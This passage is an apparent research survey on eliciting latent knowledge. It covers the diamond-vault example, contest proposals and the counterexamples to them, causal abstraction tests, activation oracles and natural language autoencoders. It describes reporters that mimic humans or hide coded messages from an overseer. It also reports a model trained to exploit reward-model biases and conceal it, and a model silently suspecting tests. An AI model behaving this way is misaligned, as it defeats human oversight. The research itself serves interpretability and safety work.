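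Two contest entries tried to fix this by also penalizing a reporter if a small change would make it work with many predictors. The memorizing reporter would be penalized, because deleting the comparison turns it back into an ordinary simulator. The Alignment Research Center responded that the same reporter could be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that it runs as before but nobody can adapt it to another purpose. Cryptographers study ways to do this, and the Center notes that many people think a very strong form of it is possible. Modifying the obfuscated reporter could be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch, yet the reporter might still be simpler and faster than the direct translator.

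This argument is about the worst case and gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce a scrambled reporter. If Christiano and colleagues had to use a powerful AI today, they would train reporters with many different penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. They think that a reporter that raises an alarm where a person would see nothing wrong is probably not simulating a person. That reasoning would fail if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

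### Changing the predictor through the reporter

Abram Demski won a prize in the contest for proposing to test a reporter by experimenting on the predictor. A person questions the reporter about a case, then picks a question $Q$ and an answer $A$ that differs from the reporter's. A program looks for the smallest change to the latent state that makes the reporter answer $A$, and reruns the part of the predictor's computation that depends on the change. The reporter then answers more questions about the new state, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

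Suppose the diamond is on the pedestal at noon, and the owner asks for a state in which it is gone. With the direct translator, the program changes the predictor's variable for the diamond at noon. The predictor recomputes what follows, so the diamond is still missing a minute later and the footage from then on shows an empty pedestal. With the human simulator, the smallest change might be to the noon frame of the footage. No later frame depends on that one, so the reporter might describe a diamond that disappears for an instant and then returns.

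The owner could set a harder test by asking for a state in which the diamond is gone but the footage still shows it. She knows the right answer because she chose it, even if no human could carry out such a theft. Labels from a person who runs the vault, by contrast, cover only tricks that person understands. The reporter has no memory of the request. If it answers by simulating someone who has seen only the footage, it will report that the diamond is there, and the owner will know it is wrong.

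This depends on making the right change. If a reporter's answer depends on many parts of the latent state, and on different parts each time, there may be no clear way to change the answer without changing anything else. The order of the predictor's computation can also differ from the order of events. A predictor that infers an earlier theft from later footage computes the theft after the footage, so changing its variable for the theft would not change the footage.

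The Alignment Research Center also describes a reporter that only appears to make the change. This reporter checks one part of the latent state, called the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person who has seen the footage. If the signal has been altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a person who has also received that message. Writing the message can take a much smaller change than removing the diamond from the predictor's model of the room, so a search for the smallest change will select the message. The reporter's later answers will then be as consistent with the supposition as a person would want.

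Random noise might erase the message before the reporter reads it, but the reporter can protect the message by repeating it. If it writes a one-bit message in five places and takes the majority, and the noise flips each bit with probability 10%, it will misread the message less than 1% of the time, whereas a direct translator that reads a single bit will be wrong 10% of the time. A developer could also limit how many variables the program may change. This would help if a real change to the diamond affected few variables, but not if it affected thousands, because five copies of a message would still be the smaller change.

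One reporter could instead make the change while a separately trained reporter answers the questions. The second reporter couldn't use the code unless both had learned the same one or it could infer the first reporter's. This makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out.

### Asking why the answers are consistent

Suppose people expect that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will probably still be there after 11. Both reporters can give answers that fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor represents objects as staying where they are, while the human simulator's fit because it looks for an explanation of the footage that a person would find plausible. Christiano and colleagues were more excited about using this difference than about any of their other approaches, though they admitted the idea was vague.

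In this proposal, a reason is a way to check that a pattern probably holds. The crudest way is to run the whole computation on many inputs and count how often the pattern holds. A much shorter reason might be available if one neuron represented the diamond's presence at 10 minutes, another represented it at 11 minutes, and a large weight connected them. Training could then search for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and add a penalty that depends on the reason.

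One version would prefer simple reasons for consistency, but this could go wrong within a single case, where the simulator's answers to different questions agree for the very simple reason that they all come from one human Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues expect the reason for the simulator's consistency across cases to be longer, because it has to explain the patterns in the predicted footage and then derive the patterns in the answers from them. They also consider preferring reasons that rely on facts about the predictor instead of the reporter, but they don't know how to define that preference.

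A further version treats the reason as evidence. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the predictor and the human are modeling the same world, and that the reporter correctly matches the parts of their models. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{reason})}{P(\text{not } H \mid \text{reason})} = \frac{P(\text{reason} \mid H)}{P(\text{reason} \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}.$$

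If the prior odds of a correct match are one in a million, a reason that is a billion times as likely under $H$ as under its negation raises the odds to 1,000 to 1. The simulator's consistency would be much weaker evidence, because a procedure that searches for consistent explanations would produce consistent answers whether or not $H$ were true.

No one has given a counterexample to this idea as specific as the scrambled reporter or the coded message, but no one has turned the idea into an exact proposal either. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the Center's later attempt to make it precise. The Center doesn't expect anyone to prove from a complex predictor's weights that a diamond present at one moment is likely to be present at the next. It thinks a weaker kind of explanation should be possible, but says it doesn't yet have an adequate notion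 of one.

The Center's candidate is heuristic reasoning that further arguments can overturn. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses this kind of reasoning. For example, if two events each happen in 10% of cases, one might first assume that both happen in 1% of cases, then revise that estimate after finding a mechanism that connects them. The Center also mentions that causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, might provide a different notion of explanation.

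Anomaly detection would use such an explanation without a full translator. The owner would look for the usual reason why the predicted footage shows a diamond, and be suspicious of a plan if that reason no longer explained the prediction. She wouldn't have to know the new reason, but she would still need an account of explanation good enough to distinguish a fake picture from a harmless new way of protecting the diamond.

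### Swapping values between two inputs

Causal abstraction defines more exactly what it means for a network to carry out the steps of a simpler algorithm. The algorithm is a set of variables, each a fixed function of the ones before it. It is an abstraction of the network if some map takes the network's states to the algorithm's states, and interventions on the two have matching effects.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, which replace an internal value on one input with the value it has on another. Let $h(x)$ be the activations of one layer on input $x$, and let $\varphi$ be an invertible function called an alignment map. It rearranges the activations into a part $v(x)$ that is supposed to hold the algorithm's variable, and a part $r(x)$ that holds everything else. To put the value from input $x'$ into a run on input $x$, the researcher replaces the activations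 with

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(v(x'),\, r(x)\big)$$

and lets the network continue. She makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the outputs. The proportion of swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In the four-state vault, the human-level model has the camera show a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has tampered with the camera. Swapping the diamond's value between two inputs gives a striking prediction:

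| Run | Diamond there | Tampering | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | yes | no | diamond |
| Second input, a hidden theft | no | yes | diamond |
| First input with the second's value for "diamond there" | no | no | empty pedestal |

Both original runs show a diamond, but the run with the swapped value should show an empty pedestal. The forecast will change in this way if the alignment map has found the predictor's variable for the diamond. If the map has instead found the variable for what the camera shows, the swap does nothing, because that variable has the same value on both inputs.

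But the owner can use the test only if she knows that the second input is a hidden theft. If she has to use untampered inputs, swapping in either variable from a case where the diamond is gone produces an empty pedestal, so both variables pass. She could let the reporter supply the values for tampered cases and require every swap to give the right result. The test would then be another consistency check, and the alignment map might be flexible enough to pass it without finding anything that the predictor represents.

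### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a sufficiently flexible map can always pass for any algorithm and network that meet five conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable. Each layer must preserve enough information to distinguish every input, and for each possible output, it must have some state that leads to that output. The network must also have enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps, and it must give the right outputs for the task.

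Roughly, the match is possible because the activations still identify the input. The alignment map can use them to recover the input, carry out the algorithm itself and store the results in the places that stand for the algorithm's variables. After a swap, the inverse map can choose activations that make the network produce the algorithm's output. This resembles Newman's objection that a claim about structure has little content if any relation counts, though here the match must also survive interventions. Sutter and colleagues call such a match a form of extreme overfitting.

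A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn, so they trained maps of several kinds. In one task, a small network received two pairs of number lists and had to decide whether the lists were equal in both pairs or in neither, rather than in only one. Linear maps had much more trouble finding the comparisons within each pair in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the network used them early. Flexible nonlinear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

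In practice, the maps didn't match an algorithm that copied the first list into an internal variable. Accuracy stayed around 50% even with nonlinear maps. Further experiments suggested that the maps weren't powerful enough, since the networks seemed to encode the list.

They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The model has to finish the sentence with the recipient's name. The algorithm they looked for has an internal variable for the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the researchers matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for all of them when their weights were random. A model with random weights has no method for finding the recipient, so the alignment map must have supplied one.

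So a perfect score on the swaps wouldn't show the vault's owner that the predictor represents the diamond the way the map indicates. A powerful enough map could build the human-level variables from any information in the latent state, including the footage.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even without such powerful maps, the usual tests can accept many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of two bits was 1. Several algorithms can do this. For example, one checks that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1, and another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

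They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the whole task on their own, and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logical operations and kept every interpretation that fit the activations. This gave 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

In the other direction, the researchers started with two algorithms and searched the network for places where interchange interventions gave perfect results. Both algorithms had such placements, 159 in total, not counting those that merely enlarged others. In the search through circuits, they also didn't count swapping the names 0 and 1 as a new interpretation.

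As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

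These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models could behave differently. But they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

All of these explanations get the network's outputs right, so an engineer who only cares about the outputs could use any of them. But the owner is asking about an internal variable. If a group of neurons represents the diamond under one accepted explanation and the picture on the screen under another, she needs some further reason to choose between them.

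### Accepting less than one explanation

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique to be useful. A researcher may only want to predict or control what a network does, and several explanations might work equally well for that. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. The owner could likewise accept explanations that differ in detail but agree on whether the diamond is there.

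She could easily resolve some of the remaining ambiguity. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) shows that when hidden factors are known only through their effects, we can relabel their values without changing anything we observe. Under further assumptions, the only possible relabelings rescale and shift the values, or preserve or reverse their order. If the diamond's position is represented by a number with an unknown scale and starting point, two labeled positions are enough to determine both.

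*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) responds to Sutter and colleagues by distinguishing structural match from representation. Theorems like theirs put no restriction on the mapping and do not address how the network represents anything. A researcher can therefore accept that a match always exists but deny that every match reveals what the network represents, though she would still have to say what else a match needs in order to reveal it.

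### Demanding that the map work on new inputs

One candidate is generalization. In the task about names, Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. A map that had found how the model represents the order of the names shouldn't depend on which names they are. Sutter and colleagues conclude that tests of generalization should be central to causal abstraction.

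Testing on new inputs would help the owner reject a map that had memorized its training cases, but not a human simulator, which answers new cases correctly whenever people can label them correctly.

### Restricting the map

The most common reply is to allow only simple maps. If $\varphi$ can only rotate the activations, it can't carry out a complicated algorithm by itself. In the task about names, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance during training, while the most flexible maps were nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues couldn't formally justify concluding from this that the model represents the order of the names linearly, though they found the conclusion tempting. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so they too may have learned some of it themselves.

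*Parasite Features* (2026) later confirmed that linearity isn't a complete safeguard. It found that some linear maps connect causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were less prone to this but failed to find meaningful representations on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

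Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that comparing interpretations at all requires accepting some ambiguity, but that researchers must still limit the permitted maps. Otherwise, any two circuits with unnecessary parts would count as having the same interpretation.

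Any such limit assumes something about how the predictor encodes its concepts. Looking for a variable in individual neurons assumes that each concept has its own neurons. Using rotations assumes that concepts are stored along directions in the space of activations, which may each involve many neurons. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts in neither way.

A wrong assumption can remove the direct translator and keep the human simulator. Suppose the predictor stores two bits, $a$ and $b$, and represents the diamond as present when they are equal. A third bit, $s$, stores what the camera will show. A linear rule takes a weighted sum of the bits and answers yes if the sum is above some threshold. No such rule can answer yes exactly when $a$ and $b$ are equal, because the sums for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ add up to the same total as those for $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$,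 so the first two can't both be above a threshold that the other two are below. But a linear rule can output $s$, which matches whether the diamond is present in every untampered case.

A developer who allowed only linear rules would therefore find one that fit all her labels. She might take this as evidence that the predictor represents the diamond linearly, when she had actually found the variable for the screen.

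## Requiring the answers to carry the predictor's information

A rule that reads only the variable for the screen gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, and so does the human simulator. The direct translator's answers carry information about the latent state that nobody could get from the footage, so a developer could try rewarding a reporter when its answers carry such information.

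### Rewarding answers that vary

Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that are hard to predict, or that change a lot when the predictor's state changes. The human simulator would then get less reward than the direct translator in any pair of cases that look alike on film.

The Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the latent state as a random seed, a number that starts a random number generator. It identifies stories that a person would believe after seeing the footage, then uses the seed to pick one. Its answers vary with the latent state but do not accurately describe it.

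This reporter can score higher than the direct translator. In the earlier example of plans with feature X, people who see a diamond on the screen give tampering a probability of 50.3%. A reporter that uses some irrelevant digit to pick stories at random will report tampering in about half of these cases. By the predictor's figures, tampering occurred in 0.49/0.495, or 99%, of them, so the direct translator gives almost the same answer every time. Its answer has an entropy (average unpredictability) of about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for the random reporter's.

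### Rebuilding the latent state from the answers

A random story is hard to use as well as hard to predict. The most popular prize-winning idea was to reward the reporter only if its answers helped a second model with some task, usually guessing the predictor's activations. In other versions, the second model predicted later observations, or tried to tamper with sensors or defend them. If the second model has limited computing power, it may be unable to work back from a random story to the seed that generated it, whereas a plain description of the room would help it immediately.

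The general objection is that the information an answer carries can differ from its ordinary meaning. The second model learns what each answer tends to occur with, and the score doesn't depend on whether a person would take the answer to mean that.

In the four-state vault, nine maps fitted the labels when the reporter had to give values for both the diamond and the tampering that were consistent with the footage. If the second model must also recover the exact state from the report, only two of those maps remain. Three states put a diamond on the screen, so they need three different reports. The labels fix the report for the untampered state, and the other two states can use the remaining reports in either order. One of the two maps is correct. With the other, the reporter is wrong about whether the diamond is there whenever someone has tampered with the camera.

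Entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the form of the answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. The Center thought these requirements could make a private convention much harder to compute, and it gave the proposals prizes because defeating them required a further pessimistic assumption. But it expected the reporter to have the most freedom in cases of possible tampering, where the observations do the least to determine the answers.

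Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and another entrant called "P", suggested removing information instead. A compressor would shorten the predictor's state until it no longer revealed the footage but could still be used to answer many questions. They hoped that lacking the footage would make it hard for a reporter to simulate a person. But the compressor could do the simulation itself and pass on a short code for what a person would believe. In theory, this code is shorter than any that allows direct translation, because it can drop everything that people wouldn't understand. The Center wasn't sure that a compressor could compute it in practice.

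### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Researchers have since built systems that describe a language model's internal state in words. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations. Their method fine-tunes a second language model, the decoder, which receives the activations in place of ordinary text.

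The training data come from conversations in which an instruction gives the assistant some property, such as talking like a pirate. A program records the target model's activations, and the decoder learns to answer questions from them, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model wrote the instructions, questions, and answers. The labels are therefore correct because they match the text. A decoder could fit them by recovering the text from the activations and answering as any reader would, much as the human simulator recovers the footage.

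In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. Their roughly one million examples came from the LatentQA conversations, seven sets of yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task that needs no labels, in which the decoder predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it receives. They trained one decoder, or oracle, for each of four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

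They then tested the oracles on models that had been given secrets by further training. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On models that followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. It did no better than an existing method at identifying which kind of bad advice a model had learned to give. On three of four such tests, the best oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only prompt the model.

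The oracles had never received activations from a model with secrets, and the secret words weren't in the prompts, so a correct answer is some evidence that information came from the activations. But the oracles often guess and don't indicate when they are guessing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists vagueness as another fault, and warns that a decoder can do well on many tests just by reconstructing the surrounding text.

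### Is the information in the activations or in the text?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined that worry in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal state but not by prompting the model.

Earlier work had tested decoders on facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As their simplest control, Li and colleagues gave the same questions and the original text to an ordinary copy of the model, without the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA decoder and the copy both averaged 64%. With Ministral, the decoder averaged 61% and the copy 68%. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a decoder has read anything beyond the input.

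Another control tested whether a decoder could recover the input text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text, then had a language model answer from the reconstruction alone. The language model got 79% of the currencies right, the same as the decoder. It did worse on athletes' sports, with 76% at best against the decoder's 84%, but did about as well on most of the other categories.

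They also needed questions that the text couldn't answer. They invented people, gave each one a country, a favorite food, a favorite sport and so on, and trained the target model on their biographies. They then gave it prompts about these people that didn't state those facts. When the facts fit stereotypes associated with the names, the decoder named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3% of the time, and its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. When the people and the facts were both pure fantasy, the decoder scored zero in every category.

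In the most telling control, Li and colleagues trained the decoder, but not the target, on the fantasy facts. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, because the target had no information about these facts. The decoder scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the category, and averaged 27%, compared with 24% when the target had also been trained on the facts. Each category had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would account for some of this, but even a guess attributes to the target information it did not have.

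This decoder behaves like a human simulator, except that it uses its own knowledge instead of the human net. It recovers a name from the activations and answers with what it has learned about that name.

Li and colleagues' result, which comes from models of about eight billion parameters, doesn't cover every decoder. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the shuffled test, wider training raised accuracy from about 5% to about 14% for the open models, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These oracles hadn't learned the biographies, so the improvement can't come from knowing the people in advance. The highest accuracy possible on this test is unclear. The target models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may not have been firmly present in the activations.

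### Passing activations through text

Decoders of this kind learn only from cases where researchers know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement with a method very close to the contest idea. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor $G$, receives only the text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces

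$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - G(z)\|^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes texts more likely if they earn a high reward, here a small reconstruction error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report the share of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average, and 1 is perfect.

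This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs began producing garbled text while their reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a passage. This alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers also penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

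The researchers tested the resulting texts on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit its reward model's biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents with access to the texts could find the cause of the behavior without searching the model's training data. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the method to the difference between a model with a secret word and the original model, and recovered the word for most of the models they tried.

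The texts also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 often suspected it was being tested without mentioning it. Signs of this suspicion appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced it. Because nobody can check the model's beliefs directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions, for example by making the prompts more realistic. The signs generally became less common, as they should if they reflect suspicion. The researchers say that this supports comparisons between conditions but doesn't make the percentages a measure of how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

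### What good reconstruction shows

Many claims in the texts are plainly false. For example, a text about a passage on Korean history may name a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the passage occurred at about the same rate throughout training, though claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one only on average, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim.

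In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and measured the effect on reconstruction. The autoencoder, for the model Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 0.84 on a scale from chance to perfect, yet changing a claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share may be higher, because the test often misses information that is there. Rewording the text had little effect, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. The score depended on the gist of the text and very little on the details.

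A similar weakness appears when the reconstructor has to choose between accounts. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) compared an activation's own text with texts for activations from other conversations, and the reconstructor chose the right one in all 320 comparisons. It chose the original over a version with a single false claim only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is about one and a half standard errors above chance. Denamganaï attributes this to training, which rewards a text for allowing its activation to be reconstructed, not for ruling out rival accounts. The false claims were all about the conversation, so anyone could check them. For claims about what a model plans or believes, labeling one account as true would already require a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

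An owner who asks whether the diamond is there needs a detail that has little effect on these scores. A text about a guarded room, a pedestal and a possible robbery might produce an excellent reconstruction that still puts the diamond in the wrong place.

The starting point may matter more than the reconstruction loss. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that trained some autoencoders first on Claude's ordinary guesses and others first on deliberately bad ones, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. Those that began with bad guesses reconstructed activations nearly as well, but 99.3% of their statements were implausible. The four-state result therefore also appears in a real network, where two ways of describing the same activations can score almost equally even though one is nearly always wrong. Much of the plausibility of ordinary autoencoders'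 readable text comes from the summaries they start from, which another model wrote after reading the input.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that results on all their tests improved early in training, but that long training could worsen results on some of the auditing tests.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) attributes part of the problem to asking for a single best guess of the activation. Suppose one text leaves an activation equally likely to be −1 or 1, and another leaves it spread along a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with the same expected error, so both texts get the same loss. The paper proposes Flow-NLA, which models the whole range of activations compatible with a text. Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness and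 slowed the growth of unsupported details in three families of models. It still rewards information about the activation, so a private convention that carried the same information would remain possible.

### Checking the meaning separately

One way to check for a private convention is to rewrite the text without changing its meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their texts, shuffled the points and translated them into French, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï found almost no loss when another model reworded the texts.

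Dingeto replaced the reconstructor instead. In small models trained on artificial stories, where he knew every fact, all five ordinary runs produced false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor relied on that wording much less (8–23% of the time, down from 53–89%) but still used the true claims. The models trained together had therefore developed their own convention. Paraphrasing the text or replacing the reconstructor can expose such a convention, but neither reveals an ordinary false statement that both reconstructors ignore.

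Dingeto proposes training the target model so that a simple probe can read chosen facts from its activations, which gives an independent check on the text. On a small language model, the probe was much better at telling true claims from false ones after this training. But the training requires the correct values of those facts, and the vault's owner doesn't have them for the tampered cases.

A stronger check is to edit the text and observe the effect on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was already planning its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted the related words to get an edited text $z'$. They passed both texts through the reconstructor and added the difference to the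 model's activation:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{G(z') - G(z)}{\|G(z') - G(z)\|}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the change might simply have made the model more likely to write it. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text for a token in the system prompt, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to the activation. Neither word names a number, so the effect is what we would expect if the text described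 how the model understood its situation. However, the model's behavior on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

In the vault example, the owner could change "the diamond is on the pedestal" to "the diamond is gone" and check whether the forecast changes to an empty pedestal. Like swapping values between inputs, this test can distinguish the diamond from its image on the screen only when she already knows that someone has tampered with the camera.

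## Matching two world models without paired examples

A labeled case pairs a latent state with the corresponding human answer. The owner of the vault has no pairs for the tampered cases, but she has plenty of unpaired material. The predictor can produce any number of latent states, and people have written a great deal about vaults, diamonds and robbers. If the latent states and the writing describe the same world, there may be only one way to match their patterns, and that map would also cover the cases nobody can label. Machine translation researchers work on a similar problem, in which a program has texts in two languages but no text that appears in both.

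### A prior over plausible translations

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when translation without paired examples could succeed, with sperm whales as their main example. They consider a known family $\Theta$ of translators, each of which maps different source texts to different English texts. They define the correct translator, $f_\star \in \Theta$, as the one that a mermaid fluent in both languages would use.

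The learner never sees a correct translation. It has source texts $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and a prior $\rho$, which says how plausible each English text is as a translation. A language model could supply the prior. The learner chooses the translator whose outputs are jointly most plausible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta} \prod_{i=1}^m \rho\big(f_\theta(x_i)\big).$$

Its error is the probability that $f_{\hat\theta}(x)$ differs from $f_\star(x)$.

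In one of their two models of language, every sentence reports that one animal eats another. Suppose an English speaker finds four such sentences plausible: sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat mysids, which are small crustaceans. The learner has three Welsh sentences and has already worked out which word is the verb. There are $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ ways to match the three Welsh nouns with different English ones. Each sentence removes some of them:

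| Welsh sentences used | Matchings that give only plausible English |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| "Eog eats bennog" | 6 |
| Also "siarc eats eog" | 2 |
| Also "siarc eats siarc" | 1 |

After two sentences, siarc, eog and bennog could mean shark, salmon and herring, or they could mean salmon, herring and mysids, each one step lower in the food chain. The third sentence rules out the second matching, which would translate it as "salmon eat salmon", a sentence that is not among the plausible ones. This leaves the learner with a roughly correct matching without using a dictionary.

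The prior doesn't have to be right about every sentence. Goldwasser and colleagues spread half of its probability over all possible sentences and the other half over the plausible ones. With the 16 possible sentences here, a plausible sentence has probability 5/32 and any other has 1/32. A correct translator that produces one implausible sentence becomes five times less likely, but it can still be the most likely translator if the others produce more implausible sentences.

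### Why a larger language can be easier

For randomly generated languages of this kind, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability the error is at most

$$C\left(\frac{\log n}{d\,\alpha^2} + \sqrt{\frac{r\log n}{m\,\alpha^2}}\right).$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $r$ is the number of source nouns, $n$ is the number of English nouns, and $d$ is the average number of plausible sentences per noun. The agreement $\alpha$ is 1 if the two languages treat the same facts as true and 0 if their facts are unrelated. More source text shrinks the right-hand term but not the left, so some ambiguity can remain no matter how much whale text is available. Halving $\alpha$ makes the left-hand term four times as large, and quadrupling $d$ offsets this.

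A richer language is easier to translate because the number of facts grows faster than the number of choices the learner has to make. Ten nouns can be matched with ten others in 3,628,800 ways, so picking one matching takes about 22 bits. If half of all ordered pairs of nouns make true sentences, there are about 50 sentences to check the matching against. With 100 nouns, picking a matching takes about 525 bits, but there are about 5,000 sentences. The number of sentences per bit therefore rises from about two to more than nine. Simulations with up to ten nouns showed the same trend.

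Their other model assumes nothing about how sentences are built. It assumes only that a share $\alpha$ of texts is nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will sooner or later turn a sensible text into nonsense. If 10% of texts are nonsense and a translator gets 100 texts wrong at random, its chance of avoiding all the nonsense is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. But many wrong translators get a chance, so the error bound depends on how many there are:

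$$O\!\left(\frac{\log|\Theta|}{\alpha \min(m,|T|)}\right),$$

where $|T|$ is the number of texts in the source language. If $\Theta$ contains every function, $\log|\Theta|$ is bigger than $|T|$ and the bound is useless. The owner would therefore need a restricted class of reporters that still includes the direct translator, as she would for most of the other conditions. The bounds also concern only how much data is enough, and finding the best translator could take too much computation.

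### Symmetries that leave the statistics unchanged

A stricter method requires the translations to have the same overall distribution as real texts in the target language. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, explain that a wrong translator can also meet this requirement. Suppose the source data are numbers that follow a bell curve with mean 50. Replacing each number $x$ with $100 - x$ gives the same bell curve. If $g^\star$ is the correct translator, $g^\star(100 - x)$ produces the same distribution of translations, but it gives 30 the translation that belongs to 70.

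They call a rearrangement like this a measure-preserving automorphism, and they prove that one exists for any continuous distribution whose density is positive throughout a region without holes. CycleGAN, a well-known method for translating images, also requires that translating an image and then translating it back returns the original, but a reversible rearrangement can meet this requirement. In their experiments, methods of this kind sometimes turned a handwritten digit into a rotated picture of a different digit.

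In the vault example, the corresponding mistake is to swap the two tampered states, one with the diamond present and one with it missing. The owner can rule out this swap only if she knows how often the diamond is present in tampered cases. If she has the wrong figure, she may choose the swapped version, as can also happen with the independence test.

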